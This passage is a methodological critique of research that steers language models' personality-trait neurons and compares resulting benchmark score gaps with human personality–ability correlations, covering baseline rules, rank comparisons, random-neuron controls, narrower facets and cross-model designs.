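But the comparisons aren't independent, because they share models and altered neurons. If the openness neurons happen to make a model write out more of its working, its scores on several benchmarks could rise together. In the extreme case, all of a trait's results would have the same sign, so 18 comparisons (three traits on six benchmarks) would amount to three coin flips. The chance of at least 12 matches would be 50%, compared with 12% for 18 independent flips.

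The real overlap is presumably smaller than that. A standard approximation for the number of independent comparisons that *n* overlapping ones are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

where *c* is the average correlation between their outcomes. If *c* is .20, 19 comparisons are worth about four. Getting at least three matches out of four by luck is unremarkable, with a chance of 31%. Nobody has published the value of *c* for these results, so the 3.2% is best read as a lower limit.

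Han and colleagues handled the same problem with a clustered bootstrap. They drew whole traits or whole tasks at random, with repeats allowed, which kept related results together. They recalculated the match rate 2,000 times to see how much it varied. The method works poorly with very few clusters, though, since three traits can produce only ten different draws.

### A rule that ignores people

Beating a coin flip is a low bar if most of the gaps have the same sign anyway. Suppose someone who knows nothing about psychology predicts that the high setting will always win. Chen and colleagues' percentages imply the following counts, assuming 42 comparisons per trait and no exact ties:

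| Trait | High setting wins | Matches for the human-based prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 38 of 42 | 38 of 42 |
| Conscientiousness | 37 of 42 | 37 of 42 |
| Neuroticism | 18 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Total | 93 of 126 (73.8%) | 99 of 126 (78.6%) |

The rule that ignores the human findings is right 73.8% of the time, almost exactly the 73.68% agreement with humans that Chen and colleagues report. The two sets of predictions differ only for neuroticism, where the human-based set gets six more matches. That gain is weak evidence, because 42 independent coin flips would produce 24 or more matches about 22% of the time.

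A second rival rule is even more accurate. It predicts that the more desirable setting of a trait always gives better performance, given that most people would rather be open, conscientious, sociable, kind and calm than the opposite. This is right in 168 of 210 comparisons across the five traits, or 80%. For openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, the rule makes exactly the same predictions as Chen and colleagues, so their scoring can't distinguish a model that reproduces the human pattern of ability from one that does better when it acts like a more admirable person.

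Extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness can distinguish the human pattern from the desirability rule. The human findings predict almost no difference between the high and low settings of these traits, but the models scored higher on average at the high setting of all three, which fits the desirability rule better.

### Comparing ranks and sizes

Another approach is to rank the traits in people and in models and see whether the order agrees:

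| Trait | Human ρ | Rank in people | Average model gap (points) | Rank in models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | .26 | 1 | +11.17 | 1 |
| Conscientiousness | .01 | 2 | +5.82 | 4 |
| Agreeableness | −.01 | 3 | +6.50 | 3 |
| Extraversion | −.02 | 4 | +10.42 | 2 |
| Neuroticism | −.08 | 5 | −1.86 | 5 |

The differences between the ranks are 0, 2, 0, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 8. The rank correlation is therefore

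1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = .60

A correlation of .60 is weak evidence of agreement when there are only five traits. Of the 120 possible orders, 21 agree with the human order at least this well, so a random order would do so 17.5% of the time. The agreement comes entirely from openness at the top and neuroticism at the bottom. The three traits between them are in reverse order, although their human correlations are too close together for the order to mean much.

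Ranking the traits by absolute size lowers the rank correlation to about .36, mainly because neuroticism rises to second place in people but stays last in the models.

### Why accuracy points don't convert into correlations

An 11-point gap between two settings of one model can't be called larger or smaller than a correlation of .26 without a population. A correlation measures differences in standard deviations, which depend on how much the members of a group vary, and testing one model at two settings provides no such group.

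The eight models that Chen and colleagues tested could serve as a makeshift one. Without steering, their BBH scores have a standard deviation of about 22 points, while their GPQA scores have one of only 2.7, because all eight were close to guessing. A gap of 10 points is therefore 0.46 standard deviations on BBH and 3.7 on GPQA. For two groups of equal size, a gap of *d* standard deviations corresponds to

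r = *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

so the same 10 points would be a correlation of .22 on one benchmark and .88 on the other. The choice of models matters as well. Leaving out the smallest one reduces the standard deviation for BBH from 22 to 15.

The size of the change in the trait is also unknown, because the steering settings aren't calibrated against how much people vary. People one standard deviation above and below the mean on openness differ by 2 × .26 = 0.52 standard deviations in general ability, which would be about 11 points on BBH using the spread of these models. That is close to openness's average gap across the six benchmarks. But if the steering moved the model three standard deviations each way, the equivalent human difference would be about 34 points.

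A population of personas could solve part of this problem. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave language models the answers of 816 Chinese adults to a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and had the models predict how each person would answer nine other questionnaires, on topics such as stress, coping and resilience. The researchers then compared the correlations across the 816 simulated people with those across the real people, using the same unit for both.

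For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the simulated correlations followed the human ones closely (R² = .92), but with a slope of 1.42. If the line passes through zero, a human correlation of .20 corresponds to a simulated one of about .28. Every model tested exaggerated the correlations to some extent. The team tested whether the match was due to chance by shuffling the simulated correlations 1,000 times. The original correlations matched the human ones far better than the shuffled ones did.

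Liu and colleagues suggest that the exaggeration arises because simulated people answer without the random error of real ones. This is plausible, because if the human questionnaires had an average reliability of about .70, correcting for unreliability would multiply the human correlations by 1 / .70 = 1.43. For an ability benchmark, it would therefore make sense to compare simulated correlations with both observed and corrected human ones.

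Nobody in that study took an ability test. To adapt the method, researchers would give a model each persona and have it take MMLU-Pro or GSM8K. They could divide by the standard deviation of the scores across personas to get a real correlation. A high correlation might still reflect descriptions of open people in the model's training data rather than any effect of openness on its reasoning. If the scores barely varied between personas, even a strong correlation would have little practical importance.

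### Controls for the steering itself

Changing a model's internal activity can alter its output even when the change has no meaning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tested this by adding a randomly chosen pattern of activity to an OLMo model. The random pattern lowered the rate of events classed as social, the study's main outcome, by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The intended patterns had much larger effects, between 18 and 34 points relative to the random one, which made the main finding more convincing. But the study compared them with only one random pattern, and another might have had a different effect.

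Visible changes in style aren't enough either. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how models represent personas, found that almost any strong enough pattern visibly changes what a model writes, but meaningful patterns more often have consistent effects across prompts. At the three layers tested, 21% to 26% of the meaningful patterns had no consistent effect, compared with 69% to 85% of random ones.

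*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) describes a closer control, which uses random neurons but keeps the same number in each layer as the real set. Matching the layers matters for personality because Deng and colleagues found their trait neurons mainly in the later layers, and altering early neurons instead could do a different amount of damage. The tool-use paper also shuffles the labels on its examples and rebuilds the steering pattern from the shuffled data. A personality study could shuffle the labels on answers from open- and closed-minded personas in the same way, which would show how much of the effect depends on the trait.

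A polarity gap removes any damage that the high and low settings share, but one setting may do more damage than the other. Suppose openness has 12,000 neurons linked to the high pole and 8,000 linked to the low one. The high setting boosts the 12,000 and switches off the 8,000, while the low setting does the reverse. The control therefore needs pairs of random sets of those sizes, which the researchers boost and switch off in the same way to produce a gap for each pair. If the trait made no difference, the real gap would have a 1 in 20 chance of being larger than the gaps from all 19 of 19 random pairs. With five pairs, even a gap larger than all five would have a 1 in 6 chance. The spread of the random gaps also gives a sensible margin for testing predictions of no difference.

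Random neurons are an imperfect control. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that when the target was GSM8K, random patterns interfered with a model's other abilities more than patterns learned from data did. For two other targets, the result varied between models. If steering trait neurons also does less damage than steering random ones, the control will overstate the damage from steering.

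Researchers also need to check that they induced the trait in each model they test. Deng and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each model, but on their ten-point scale for how well the high and low settings expressed the trait, agreeableness still scored 9.87 in Qwen2.5-7B and only 7.43 in Mistral-7B. Grading the benchmark answers themselves for signs of the trait would be even better, because a model can sound open-minded about lending money to a friend and show no sign of it when answering a multiple-choice physics question.

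Testing several strengths would help too. If the trait causes the gap in scores between the two poles, the gap should grow as graders see more of the trait, at least until the writing becomes incoherent. If general damage causes it, scores should fall at both poles as the strength increases.

### Testing narrower traits

The human record makes bolder predictions about narrow traits than about the Big Five, and some of them go in opposite directions within one trait. These are the corrected correlations with quantitative reasoning, the closest match for GSM8K:

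| Broad trait | Narrower trait | Samples | People | ρ | 80% credibility interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | Ideas | 17 | 2,603 | .22 | .11 to .34 |
| Openness | Aesthetics | 8 | 73,152 | −.15 | −.18 to −.11 |
| Extraversion | Enthusiasm | 18 | 30,193 | .19 | .14 to .24 |
| Extraversion | Sociability | 44 | 84,335 | −.13 | −.22 to −.04 |
| Neuroticism | Depression | 24 | 51,201 | −.25 | −.38 to −.12 |
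| Neuroticism | Uneven-tempered | 30 | 81,116 | .02 | −.06 to .10 |

A model induced to love ideas or to be enthusiastic should therefore do better on GSM8K, while one induced to be sociable should do worse and one induced to love art should do slightly worse. Assuming that the high setting of a trait always scores better would get two of these four predictions wrong, and so would assuming that the desirable setting does. A result that matched all four would be much harder to explain away than another positive gap for openness.

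The predictions for aesthetics and sociability are less secure than the others because most of the participants they are based on probably came from a few very large samples. Researchers could start with ideas, enthusiasm and depression, and include the uneven-tempered facet as a case where no difference is predicted.

The method for finding trait neurons would probably work for this. Deng and colleagues based their questions on a 300-item questionnaire that covers separate facets of each trait, including imagination, artistic interests and intellect for openness. They have about 36,000 questions per trait, or roughly 6,000 for each of openness's six facets if the questions are spread evenly. Neurons for two facets of the same trait may overlap, which would make the work harder but would also be worth knowing.

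### The case for comparing only signs

Comparing only the signs of the effects avoids the problem of units, because nobody has to decide how many accuracy points equal a correlation of .26, or how open the open setting is. It also doesn't assume that the effects should be equal in size. The evidence is correlational in people and experimental in models, so we wouldn't expect equal sizes even if the models resembled people perfectly. Whether the effects go in the same direction as in people is a reasonable question for a first study of a new method, and Han and colleagues compared signs with human expectations in their study of behaviour.

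Most traits don't have a consistent sign in people for a model to match. Extraversion's true correlation with general ability is positive in some settings and negative in others, so either result from a model would resemble some human study. Restricting the comparison to correlations whose intervals exclude zero would keep openness for most of the benchmarks and neuroticism only for tests of knowledge. A model can easily match the human sign for openness, but it would also do so if it simply scored higher on the high setting of every trait.

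Sign-only scoring can still work if researchers choose roughly equal numbers of positive and negative predictions, so that always guessing the same sign is right only about half the time. The narrow traits are the best source of such a mix. But researchers would no longer be testing whether extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness make little difference, which is where the models in Chen and colleagues' study look least like people.

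### Correlating traits and scores across many models

Researchers could measure the traits and test scores of many models and correlate the two, instead of changing one model. Most of the human research uses this design, so they could compare the resulting correlation with Stanek and Ones's figures.

A study needs about 114 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .26, and about 1,200 to have the same chance of detecting neuroticism's −.08. The models also have to be reasonably independent. A hundred retrained versions of one model, like those in Wang and colleagues' study, would not be, because they would share most of their abilities and tendencies.

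Training can also create a correlation by itself. Han and colleagues compared six base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. They should also do better on tests of instruction following, such as IFEval. In a group containing both kinds of model, openness would predict IFEval scores even if it had no effect on them.

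Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing models of similar size and training, but that leaves fewer models to compare. They would also need a better measure of the traits than a questionnaire, because models' self-descriptions predicted their behaviour poorly in Han and colleagues' tests.
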